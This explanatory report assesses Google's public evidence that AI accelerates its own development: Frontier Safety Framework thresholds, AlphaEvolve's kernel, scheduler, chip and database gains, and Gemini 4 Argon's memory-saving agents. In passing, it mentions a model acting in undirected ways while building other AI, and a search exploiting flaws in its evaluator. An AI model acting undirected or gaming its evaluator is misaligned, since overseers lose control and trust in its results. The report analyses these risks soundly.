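# Public evidence of AI accelerating research and engineering inside Google

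## What counts as acceleration, and the thresholds Google has set

Google uses its own AI to write software, tune its chips and data centres, and help with research, including research on future AI models. How much this speeds up the company matters beyond Google because AI that accelerates AI development could start a feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems helps develop the next one faster. The public figures come almost entirely from Google, which has published computing savings, the share of new code that AI writes, timings of engineering projects, and, in October 2026, an assessment of its own AI research.

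Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. Google created it in 2023 by merging its Brain research team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The laboratory develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. The newest is Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September as a model for coding, office knowledge work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

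The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. It defines "critical capability levels", thresholds of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes countermeasures. Most concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Two concern machine-learning research and development, and they are the closest thing Google has to an official definition of AI speeding up AI development.

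### The two thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) contains the current wording of the thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation threshold if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

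Neither definition contains a number. "Substantially" could mean a quarter faster or three times faster, and "historical rates" has no dates. Google has reworded the thresholds twice since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* appeared in May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had the most exact wording and included figures. Google removed the figures seven months later in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025).

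| Version | Verb in the acceleration threshold | Example of size | Baseline | What full automation means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, May 2024 | "could" | 3 times the pace of algorithmic progress | none | the whole AI research pipeline, at a fraction of human labour costs |
| Version 2.0, February 2025 | "can or has been used" | 2 times the pace of AI progress | 2020–2024 | the whole pipeline, at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
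| Version 3.0, September 2025, and Version 3.1, April 2026 | "has been used" | none | "historical rates" | the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

The change from three times to two times may not lower the threshold, because the first figure applies to algorithmic progress (better methods for getting the same result from less computing) and the second to AI progress as a whole. Suppose algorithmic progress accounts for half of AI progress. If its pace triples and the other half's stays the same, AI progress as a whole moves at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2 times the old rate, so the two examples describe the same threshold.

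Losing the baseline probably matters more than losing the number. If a laboratory's pace rises by the same factor each year and doubles between 2024 and 2026, its 2026 pace is only about 1.4 times its 2025 pace. A baseline that moves forward includes years when AI was already helping, so it hides part of the effect the threshold is meant to catch. The wording also leaves unclear whether it refers to Google's progress or the whole field's. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which introduced version 3.0, says Google sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. It does not mention the missing figures, and the new definition is less precise for anyone outside Google who wants to test the acceleration threshold.

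The change of verb also matters because the present wording, "has been used", excludes a model that could double the pace of Google's research but that Google has not yet put to work. "Can or has been used" would have covered it. Progress also shows up only over months, so a model will have been in use for a good while before anyone can demonstrate that it has sped up research. Google's "alert thresholds" are a partial remedy. They are set slightly earlier than the critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment.

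The automation threshold, by contrast, is about what a model can do, whether or not Google has let it do so. The word "any" is ambiguous. On the natural reading, the model must be able to replace any team one might name, so a model that could replace a group of performance engineers but not the people who plan the next large training run would fall short. A looser reading, on which one team is enough, is grammatically possible and would set a far lower bar. The clause about cost excludes a model that could do the work only at many times what the people cost. Because the two thresholds use different verbs, a very capable model that nobody uses could reach the automation threshold without reaching the acceleration threshold.

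Google gives two reasons for monitoring models' research ability. Someone who stole a model capable of such research could use it to build more powerful ones faster than society could adapt. Flynn and colleagues add that the model itself might act in ways nobody directed while helping to develop and deploy other AI.

When a model reaches either threshold, Google DeepMind must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at a recommended security level or justify a different level as adequate. The recommended level is stricter for automation than for acceleration. Before releasing the model outside the company or using it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research, Google DeepMind must also write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its governance body must agree.

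For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw a harmful ability out of a model. For AI research, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google does, so it allows itself to use information about its own progress at speeding up research, alongside formal tests of the model. Internal productivity figures can therefore count as evidence on whether Google has crossed its own threshold. This approach also leaves Google as the main judge of whether it has. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reviewed the April update and thought it an improvement overall, but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework puts no number on "substantially", so Google also judges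 what that word means. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google reports seeing no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research, a conclusion that depends heavily on the qualifier "end-to-end".

### Three quantities that public claims confuse

AI does a growing part of the work at AI companies, and observers disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some who take it as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both groups can cite true figures because the available figures measure different things.

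The amount of work AI does is expressed as a share, such as the percentage of new code that a model wrote or of experiments that it launched. A company can calculate this share with only a rule for what counts as the AI's work, without measuring how long the work takes. An engineer who accepts a long block of suggested code and then spends the afternoon repairing it raises the share but may save no time.

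Task speed-up is the time a job takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a job takes six hours without AI and two hours with it, the speed-up is 3. This is harder to measure than a share, because someone who repeats a job has already learned from doing it the first time. Someone has to time comparable jobs, assign AI at random to some workers and withhold it from others, or ask people to guess how long they would have needed, which is the easiest method but the least reliable. People also tend to use AI for the work it does well, so an average over those jobs overstates what it would do for the rest. Some of the jobs would not have been done at all without AI. If an analyst produces ten extra charts because AI makes them quick to make, comparing them with ten charts drawn by hand counts a large saving in hours that nobody would have spent.

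End-to-end acceleration is the rate of overall AI progress with AI's help divided by what the rate would have been without it. Google's acceleration threshold uses this ratio. It also reflects the parts of the process that AI doesn't speed up, such as training runs that last for weeks, queues for chips, meetings, reviews, and decisions about what to try next. A company can therefore accurately report a high share of AI-written code and large task speed-ups while its end-to-end acceleration stays close to 1.

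### Amdahl's law

The usual tool for getting from a task speed-up to an overall one is a rule named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. In its general form it reads:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the original working time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, the affected part took f and now takes f / k, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the formula.

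For example, a monthly sales report might take ten hours, with four spent writing and six spent chasing figures from colleagues and waiting for approval. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, f is 0.4 and k is 4. The report then takes seven hours, so the overall speed-up is 10 / 7, or about 1.4. Even if the writing took no time, the report would still take six hours, and the speed-up would be about 1.7. In general, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large k becomes.

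The formula can also be used to find how much of a process's time the affected work must fill to produce a given overall speedup. Doubling the pace of a process, Google's example in version 2.0, requires that share to be 75% if AI makes the affected work three times faster, and about 56% if AI makes it ten times faster. Because f is a share of time, a share of output cannot replace it. Suppose AI writes 80% of a team's code and coding goes twice as fast, but coding takes up only a quarter of a project's time. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.75 + 0.125), or about 1.14. A press release could truthfully report the 80% or the doubled coding speed, although the project as a whole would be only about 14% faster.

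The law is a first approximation and can err in both directions. It treats the rest of the job as fixed, but a large volume of AI-written code may increase the time people spend on review, making the true gain smaller than the formula gives. The gain may also be larger, because people rearrange their work around whatever has become faster. Researchers who can build an experiment in an hour may run many small trials before committing to an expensive one, and so spend less time waiting for big runs that fail. AI can also shorten the wait directly by making training more efficient, which faster typing would not do. Because f can change in these ways, a research laboratory has to guess its value, and any estimate of end-to-end acceleration built on the formula depends on the accuracy of that guess.

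### Why faster progress does not prove that AI caused it

One way to avoid the guesswork is to measure how fast models improve, instead of looking at individual tasks. But faster improvement can have causes other than AI assistance. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind planned its schedule of safety tests around "effective compute", a single measure of a model's performance that combines model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and computing power. A company can raise any of these by spending more. A larger staff can also speed up progress, because it can try more ideas in a year and so produce better algorithms and data.

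The causes of faster progress are easy to confuse, as a simplified example shows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory quadruples its computing power in one year and doubles its efficiency, effective compute rises eightfold, which is three doublings. If it then increases computing power eightfold the next year and doubles efficiency again, effective compute rises sixteenfold, which is four doublings. Progress has sped up by a third, entirely because the laboratory bought more chips, but someone looking only at the models' scores could not tell whether chips or AI assistants were responsible.

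A steady pace of progress is also weak evidence that AI contributes nothing. Good ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, or growth in computing power may slow, and AI could then be contributing a great deal by keeping the pace from dropping. A steady pace is still fairly good evidence that the acceleration threshold has not been crossed, since its wording requires progress to have actually sped up.

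AI can also speed up its own development indirectly, when successful AI products bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips and researchers. No model does any of the research in this case, so the phrase "used to accelerate AI development" does not fit it well.

Google's threshold thus requires evidence that the pace has risen substantially and separate evidence that the use of AI is the reason. Showing that AI is the reason requires an estimate of what the same people, with the same chips, would have achieved without it. An experiment can provide that estimate for a single task, but nobody can run one for a year of a laboratory's work. The estimate for a year has to come from a model of how computing power, staff and algorithms combine, and it depends on that model's assumptions.

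## AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

An engineer can time the old and new versions of a piece of code on the same chip, but nobody can make the same comparison for a year of research. Google DeepMind made this comparison with AlphaEvolve, a system announced in May 2025 that uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best in an automatic test. It applied AlphaEvolve to code that helps train Gemini, and reported that training then took 1% less time.

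### How the search works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system in which language models wrote code to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch worked on one Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts from a small model. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the new system can rework files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only a few thousand attempts from much stronger models.

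A person first supplies a working program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting version can be crude, even a function that always returns the same number, as long as it runs. The evaluator is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate to build a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns the graph's size.

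AlphaEvolve then draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions on how to propose changes. Users can add equations, code or research papers to the prompt. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a separate database and improves in the same way as the programs.

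In the 2025 work, the prompt went to one of two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the candidates, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. The model answers with a list of edits, each containing a passage of the existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to produce a new candidate, the child.

The evaluator scores the child. To save computing time, it can start with small or easy tests and drop any program that does badly before running more demanding ones. AlphaEvolve stores the child and its scores in the database, and the next round draws on them.

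AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs in its database, because a search that always builds on the current best program tends to get stuck at a solution that no small change can improve. It uses two older ideas to preserve this variety. It keeps the best program of each of many different types, so an unusual program stays in the database even if it isn't the fastest, and it divides the programs into "islands" that evolve largely apart from each other. The stock of scored programs grows during the search, but the language models do not change.

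### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and reran the system to find out which ones matter, a test called an ablation. They used two mathematical problems. One was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping.

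On the matrix problem they tried five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

- one that gave the model the same starting program every time, so that no candidate could build on an earlier success;
- one with no problem-specific context in the prompt;
- one that did not evolve the prompt's instructions;
- one that could change only a single function instead of the whole file;
- one that used a single small model.

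On the kissing number problem, Novikov and colleagues tested only the versions without evolution and without context. They averaged over three runs with different random seeds and report that every part they removed had significantly improved the results.

The version without evolution amounts to asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Its weaker results suggest that AlphaEvolve's success does not come only from the number of attempts. The small-model version matters for recursive self-improvement because, if AlphaEvolve works better with better models, each new Gemini should make it a better optimiser. But this was one comparison, between a small model and a mixture of two, and it is weak evidence of how quickly results improve as models do. Neither problem involved kernels, the small and heavily used programs that run a single operation on an AI chip. The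 ablations cannot rule out that a simpler search would have done nearly as well on the code that trains Gemini.

### Cutting a multiplication into tiles

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Google does this on its own AI chips, called TPUs. A TPU has a small amount of fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic and a much larger, slower memory further away. The matrices are too big for the fast memory, so the kernel, the program that carries out the multiplication, cuts them into rectangular tiles and works on a few at a time.

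Tile size affects speed. Suppose a simple kernel multiplies two square matrices with n rows and n columns, using square tiles with sides of length t. It has to read about 2n³ / t numbers from slow memory, so doubling t halves the reading. But the tiles in use have to fit into fast memory together, and large tiles may fit the matrix badly. Covering 1,100 rows takes five tiles of side 256, which span 1,280 rows, or three tiles of side 512, which span 1,536. If the kernel fills the gap with zeros, it processes 16% more rows with the smaller tiles and 40% more with the larger ones. The best choice also depends on which other operations share the kernel and on details of the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

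Engineers have traditionally chosen tile sizes in one of two ways. They can have a program try many sizes for a given matrix shape, but must repeat the search whenever the shape changes, which interrupts research. Or an expert can write a heuristic, a rule that takes any shape and returns a tile size. Google had an expert-designed heuristic for an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training and used AlphaEvolve to look for a better one.

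The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and split the shapes in half. AlphaEvolve ran each candidate heuristic on real TPUs with the first half and tried to minimise the kernel's running time. The team held back the other half to check that the winning heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search. A heuristic determines only how the work is divided, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make it give a wrong answer.

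The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new heuristic than with the expert's. Google put the heuristic into production, and Novikov and colleagues report that it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The heuristic changes the tiling but not the mathematics of the multiplication, so this gain is separate from AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

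This was a good test because it used real hardware, realistic shapes and a baseline designed by an expert. But Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the 23% comes from the held-back shapes alone, or how much the gain varied between shapes. They also do not say whether they measured the 1% in a full training run or calculated it from the kernel's share of the time. And they did not compare the new heuristic with an exhaustive search over tile sizes, so it is unknown how close the heuristic comes to the best possible tiling.

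Nobody outside Google has confirmed either number. Google published AlphaEvolve's mathematical results in a notebook that anyone can check, but not the tiling heuristic or the timings behind the 23%. Work elsewhere makes a gain over expert code believable. *AVO* (2026), a related system that uses a coding agent to propose changes, produced kernels that consistently outperformed expert-tuned versions of two AI operations. Those results also come from the system's own developers.

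### What the 23% and the 1% imply together

Google has not published the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but the two figures are enough to estimate it. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel now needs 1 / 1.23 of its former time, which is about 81%. It therefore saves about 18.7% of the time it used to take. Call its original share of training time f. Since training as a whole became 1% shorter,

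f × (1 − 1 / 1.23) = 0.01, so f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053.

The kernel took up about 5.3% of training time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only that much (Amdahl's law).

This estimate is rough. Google rounded the 1%, so the true figure could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. The calculation also assumes that the average gain across shapes matches the gain in an actual training run, where some shapes are far more common than others. None of these uncertainties would make the kernel a large part of training.

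Speeding up the same kernel again would save less time. After the first speed-up, it accounts for about 4.4% of the slightly shorter training time, so a second speed-up of 1.23 times would save about 0.8%. Larger savings have to come from other code. They are probably possible, because the kernel's original share of about 5% suggests that it handles only some of the matrix multiplications in training. But to cut training time by 10% with speed-ups of this size, AlphaEvolve would have to improve code that takes up more than half of that time.

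### Engineering time and the FlashAttention result

Google also claims that AlphaEvolve saves people's time. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering, and that AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement from the same week, says "weeks of expert effort" instead of months. If "days" means three, the task became seven times faster if it used to take three weeks, or about thirty times faster if it used to take three months.

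Neither account describes a timed comparison. Both compare people's working time with a machine's running time, and it is unclear whether the "days" include the hours engineers spent collecting shapes, writing the evaluator and reviewing the result. Even so, this saving could matter more than the 1%, because it can recur. Engineers have to tune kernels again for new chips, and until they finish, models train on those chips more slowly than they could.

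The largest speed-up that Google reported for AI code in 2025 was to FlashAttention, and it is not directly connected with training. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that a compiler had produced from the engineers' program. People rarely edit such code by hand, and the compiler had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement) and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

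These figures apply to one configuration of one model, running on GPUs instead of Google's TPUs. They cover inference, when a trained model produces answers for users. Faster inference makes a model cheaper to run, which also helps researchers who use it for experiments, but the 32% cannot be added to the saving in training time. Novikov and colleagues describe building such improvements into compilers as a future possibility and give no figure for the speed of the whole model.

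The FlashAttention task also needed more checking than the tiling task, because an edit could make the code faster but wrong. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original code's output on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Why the method needs an automatic score

The experts had to check only the final version of the FlashAttention code, and they could not have checked every candidate. When Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of its training pipelines, the system went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, according to a Klarna statement in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. That is about one every five minutes. At an hour per candidate, an engineer would have needed about three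 working years to judge them all.

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single candidate, provided that many machines share the work. That is enough to time a kernel or train a small model, but AlphaEvolve cannot judge an idea by training a full-sized Gemini with it. Training a leading model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, for example, would use 21.6 million chip-hours, more than 200,000 times as much.

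Researchers can avoid part of this problem by trying ideas on small models. AlphaEvolve supports this, and in an example from the white paper, a language model rewrites an image classifier's structure and training method. But an improvement that helps a small model may shrink or disappear in a large one, so someone still has to decide whether the idea deserves an expensive test.

Other parts of AI research have no obvious score at any scale. Someone has to decide which abilities the next model should have, work out why a training run has gone wrong, and notice when a benchmark no longer measures anything useful. A poor score can do more harm than none, because the search will favour any program that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to judge qualities that have no formula, such as a program's simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues had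 not optimised the system for this. They name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

Writing a good evaluator can be a research problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The tiling work probably needed much less of this, since running time is easy to define and measure. This is one reason kernels were a natural place to start, and why success with them is a poor guide to how well the method would work on the rest of AI research.

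### A model that improves its own training

Google DeepMind presents the tiling result as a case of AI improving itself. Novikov and colleagues write that Gemini "optimizes its own training process", and the announcement claims that the result improved the training of the models underlying AlphaEvolve. This is true of Gemini as a family of models, but Google had already trained the models that wrote the new heuristic, so the benefit goes to their successors.

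People also did much of the work. They chose the kernel, decided what to measure, collected the shapes and put the result into production. The white paper credits one person with leading the kernel project, another with significant contributions, and two of its authors with working on it. AlphaEvolve did the part in between, where an engineer would otherwise think of a rule, try it and adjust it. Customers describe a similar division of labour. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's post that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

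For self-improvement to build on itself, each gain has to make the next one easier to find. A 1% cut in training time hardly does that. Google can finish the same model slightly sooner or train a slightly larger one, but neither would make AlphaEvolve's suggestions noticeably better. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% every three months, training would take only about 4% less time after a year. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and estimate that the feedback loop takes months. As a next step, they propose a potentially stronger loop, in which Google would train future models on what AlphaEvolve has found so that the models could reach similar results without such a long search. They report no test of this proposal.

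Google's later accounts of AlphaEvolve contain no new figure for Gemini's training. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeats the original 23% and 1%. Google DeepMind's one-year review, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and reports new results for chips and storage. It also mentions progress on the building blocks of neural networks and on synthetic training data, but without numbers. The July 2026 post announcing that AlphaEvolve was open to all Google Cloud customers does not update the training figure either. The lack of a new figure is only weak evidence that the gains have stopped, since Google has commercial reasons not to disclose a training advantage.

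The training gains Google reported in 2026 were its customers', and they were much larger than Gemini's. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, sped up both the training and the running of its molecular simulation models about fourfold. Klarna's search covered a whole training pipeline and led to deep changes in the model's design, whereas the Gemini result came from one rule in one kernel. Experts had probably also spent less time tuning these companies' code than Gemini's. Both companies' results appear in Google's promotion of a product it sells, with no independent measurement.

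Google has also built systems that write whole kernels. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a group of AI agents that plan, write, debug and test kernels for TPUs, either step by step with an engineer or on their own. Google reports on its developer forum that MaxKernel cut the running time of one attention kernel to 2.856 milliseconds, from 3.12 for a version that people had written and optimised. This reduction of about 8.5% applies to inference, as does the FlashAttention result.

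## AlphaEvolve and Argon in Google's data centres and chips

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on systems that serve the whole company: the software that distributes work among its data centres, the design of its AI chips, and its databases. In September 2026, Google reported a further result from Gemini 4 Argon, whose agents (programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself) had looked for wasted memory in the data centres. These improvements affect many more machines than a faster training kernel does, but much of those machines' work is unrelated to AI research.

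### How machines strand resources

Borg is the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs both memory and cores, the separate processing units of a chip. A machine with no free memory cannot take another job, even if half its cores are idle. Engineers call those idle cores stranded. Free memory is stranded in the same way when a machine has no free cores.

Suppose machine A has 8 cores and 32 GB of memory free, and machine B has 16 cores and 16 GB. A job arrives that needs 4 cores and 16 GB. If Borg puts it on B, B has 12 cores left but no memory. The next job needs 12 cores and 12 GB. Together the machines have 20 cores and 32 GB free, but A has too few cores and B has no free memory, so the job must wait. If Borg had put the earlier job on A, the new one would have fit on B.

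Borg has to place each job without knowing what will arrive next, so it scores the machines using a rule of thumb. Computer scientists had studied such rules long before AlphaEvolve. *Resource Allocation using Virtual Clusters* (2010) lists several that sort jobs by the sum of their processor and memory needs, or by the ratio between them. *Dynamic Fractional Resource Scheduling vs. Batch Scheduling* (2011) describes one that looks for a job needing more memory than processor time when a machine has more memory than processor time to spare. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg's engineers had already replaced its original scoring method with a hybrid meant to reduce such imbalances.

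### The scoring rule

AlphaEvolve's rule uses two fractions. Let c be the share of a machine's free cores that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

score = −(c + m + m / c + c / m)

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. In the example, the 4-core job would take half of A's free cores and half of its free memory, so A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On B it would take a quarter of the cores and all the memory, for a score of −(0.25 + 1 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.5. Borg would choose A and avoid stranding B's cores.

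The sum c + m is small on machines with plenty of room. The two ratios add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and they grow without limit as the shares diverge. Neither share can exceed 1 on a machine that has room for the job, so c + m is at most 2, and balance matters more than room when the shares differ greatly. A machine on which one share is about four times the other always ranks below a perfectly balanced one, even if the job would fill the balanced machine completely.

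Sums and ratios of the two needs were both on the 2010 list, so AlphaEvolve combined known principles in a way that suits Google's mix of jobs and machines.

### From simulator to live machines

An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg was then using. Novikov and colleagues report that a simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate on historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. The team then tested the best candidate on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

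The risk was low because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also valued being able to read the code. If Borg makes an odd choice, an engineer can work out the score by hand and see which term was responsible, whereas a neural network's weights give no comparable explanation. The formula is also easier to predict and can be deployed as a few lines of code.

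Novikov and colleagues say in their announcement of AlphaEvolve that the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025. A model older than the Gemini 2.0 models in the white paper must therefore have written it. Evidently, a modest language model can produce a useful result of this kind when it has a good simulator.

### What 0.7% of worldwide computing means

The 0.7% is extra room for jobs on machines Google already owns. In a fleet of a million machines, it would equal the capacity of about 7,000. The rule doesn't make any program run faster, although some may start sooner.

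Stranding is also only one kind of waste. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* notes that Google's users tend to request more memory than their jobs need, so that the jobs are not killed for exceeding their limit. Borg can reclaim what running jobs leave unused, a technique that *10 Observations on Google Cluster Trace + 2 Measures for Cluster Utilization Enhancement* (2015) describes as very effective. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether their percentage counts capacity that jobs can reserve or capacity that jobs use, how they combined cores and memory into one number, or how they worked out what the old rule would have stranded on live machines.

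Nobody outside Google appears to have checked the 0.7% figure. Google published the formula, so an outsider could test it on records of Borg's past workloads, such as the trace that *10 Observations* analyses. That would show whether the formula packs jobs well, but reproducing the percentage would also require the old rule and current data on the fleet.

The rule raised Google's usable capacity by 0.7% once, and capacity has stayed that much higher than it would otherwise have been. Google's phrase "continuously recovers" refers to this lasting gain, not to a series of new ones. The saving gets larger in absolute terms as the fleet grows, but the fleet's growth rate does not change. Google would need about a hundred improvements of this size, each building on the last, to double its capacity. Better packing alone could not supply them, since it can recover only stranded resources.

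Growth in demand also helps show how large 0.7% is. Google's data centres processed about 3.2 quadrillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a month by its 2026 developer conference, up from 480 trillion in May 2025, according to Network World's *Google transforms its data center architecture for agent era*. At that pace, the number of tokens rises by 0.7% in less than a day and a half. The computing needed to process tokens probably grows more slowly than their number, but even at half the rate, a 0.7% rise would take less than three days.

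How much of the recovered capacity helps AI research is unknown. The formula covers cores and memory but not TPUs, though AI work also needs ordinary processors. Mark Lohmeyer, a Google vice president for AI infrastructure, says in Network World's *Q&A* that ordinary processors coordinate agents, run the tools agents call, and run evaluations during reinforcement learning. If AI research gets a proportionate share of the recovered capacity, it has 0.7% more cores and memory. If it uses a tenth of the fleet and Google gave it everything the formula recovered, it has 7% more. Neither increase would speed up research much if researchers are mainly waiting for TPUs.

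### Circuits for the next TPUs

AlphaEvolve's work on chips is closer to AI research, but the gain is harder to establish. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software turns the description into logic gates. Before that step, skilled engineers may spend months rewriting the description to make the chip smaller or reduce its power use.

Google gave AlphaEvolve a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The circuit is not public, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers shows how bits can be unnecessary. The product always fits into 16 bits, so if a circuit sets aside 18, engineers can remove two without changing any answer.

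Engineers can't patch a circuit after the chip is made, so this work needed stricter checks than the scheduling rule. Google required the proposal to pass formal checks that the circuit still worked correctly, and its own TPU designers confirmed that it did. Outsiders can't compare the original and revised circuits because they don't have access to either.

The white paper also reports that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process. The finished chip would therefore probably have lacked the extra bits anyway, and AlphaEvolve may have saved no area or power. Its contribution was to make the fix earlier, in code that engineers can read. The announcement published that week says Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU but doesn't mention that the synthesis tools also found it.

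Google made a stronger claim a year later, in a May 2026 review by Novikov and colleagues that describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the review, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. This seems to be more than the removal of spare bits, but the review does not identify the circuit or give any figure for area, power or speed. The gains between TPU generations don't show how much AlphaEvolve contributed either. TPU 8t, the training chip Google announced in April 2026, is about 2.8 times as powerful as its predecessor, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), but the review attributes none of this gain to AlphaEvolve.

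Each circuit improvement is a one-off, although Google can look for more in every new generation of chips. New generations arrive roughly once a year, but Lohmeyer says design work starts two or more years ahead. A better circuit found today would not help train a model for a couple of years, which makes this a slow route to recursive self-improvement.

### Fewer writes in Spanner

The May 2026 review also contains a result for Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree. A database with this design typically collects new entries in memory, writes them to storage in sorted batches, and later merges the batches into larger files, so it writes the same entry to storage several times. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage divided by the amount in the original request. If saving 1 GB leads to 10 GB of writing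 in total, the write amplification is 10.

AlphaEvolve refined the rules that govern this merging and cut write amplification by 20%, from 10 to 8 in the example. Less writing leaves storage devices freer for other work and makes them last longer. But a database can also reduce writing by merging less often, which leaves more files to search for each read. Google does not report whether read speed changed, or whether the 20% was measured on live databases or in a test.

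According to the review, AlphaEvolve produced compiler insights that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. It also found better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when a small, fast memory fills up. This took two days, while earlier work had taken people months. Like the kernel tuning claim, this task speed-up is not supported by a timed comparison. All these figures are Google's own, with no sign of an outside check.

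The savings in databases and software storage benefit Google's services and cloud customers generally, and AI research is only one of many users. They are relevant to acceleration mainly because they show that AlphaEvolve has kept producing results on new problems, so the method is repeatable even though each saving happens once. It is unclear how repeatable the method is, because Google lists the successes without saying how many problems it tried or how much engineering time each one took.

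### Memory savings from Gemini 4 Argon

Unlike AlphaEvolve, Argon's agents apparently found their own targets to optimize. They studied performance data from across the fleet, then found and applied memory savings autonomously, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*, a Romanian report on Kavukcuoglu's announcement.

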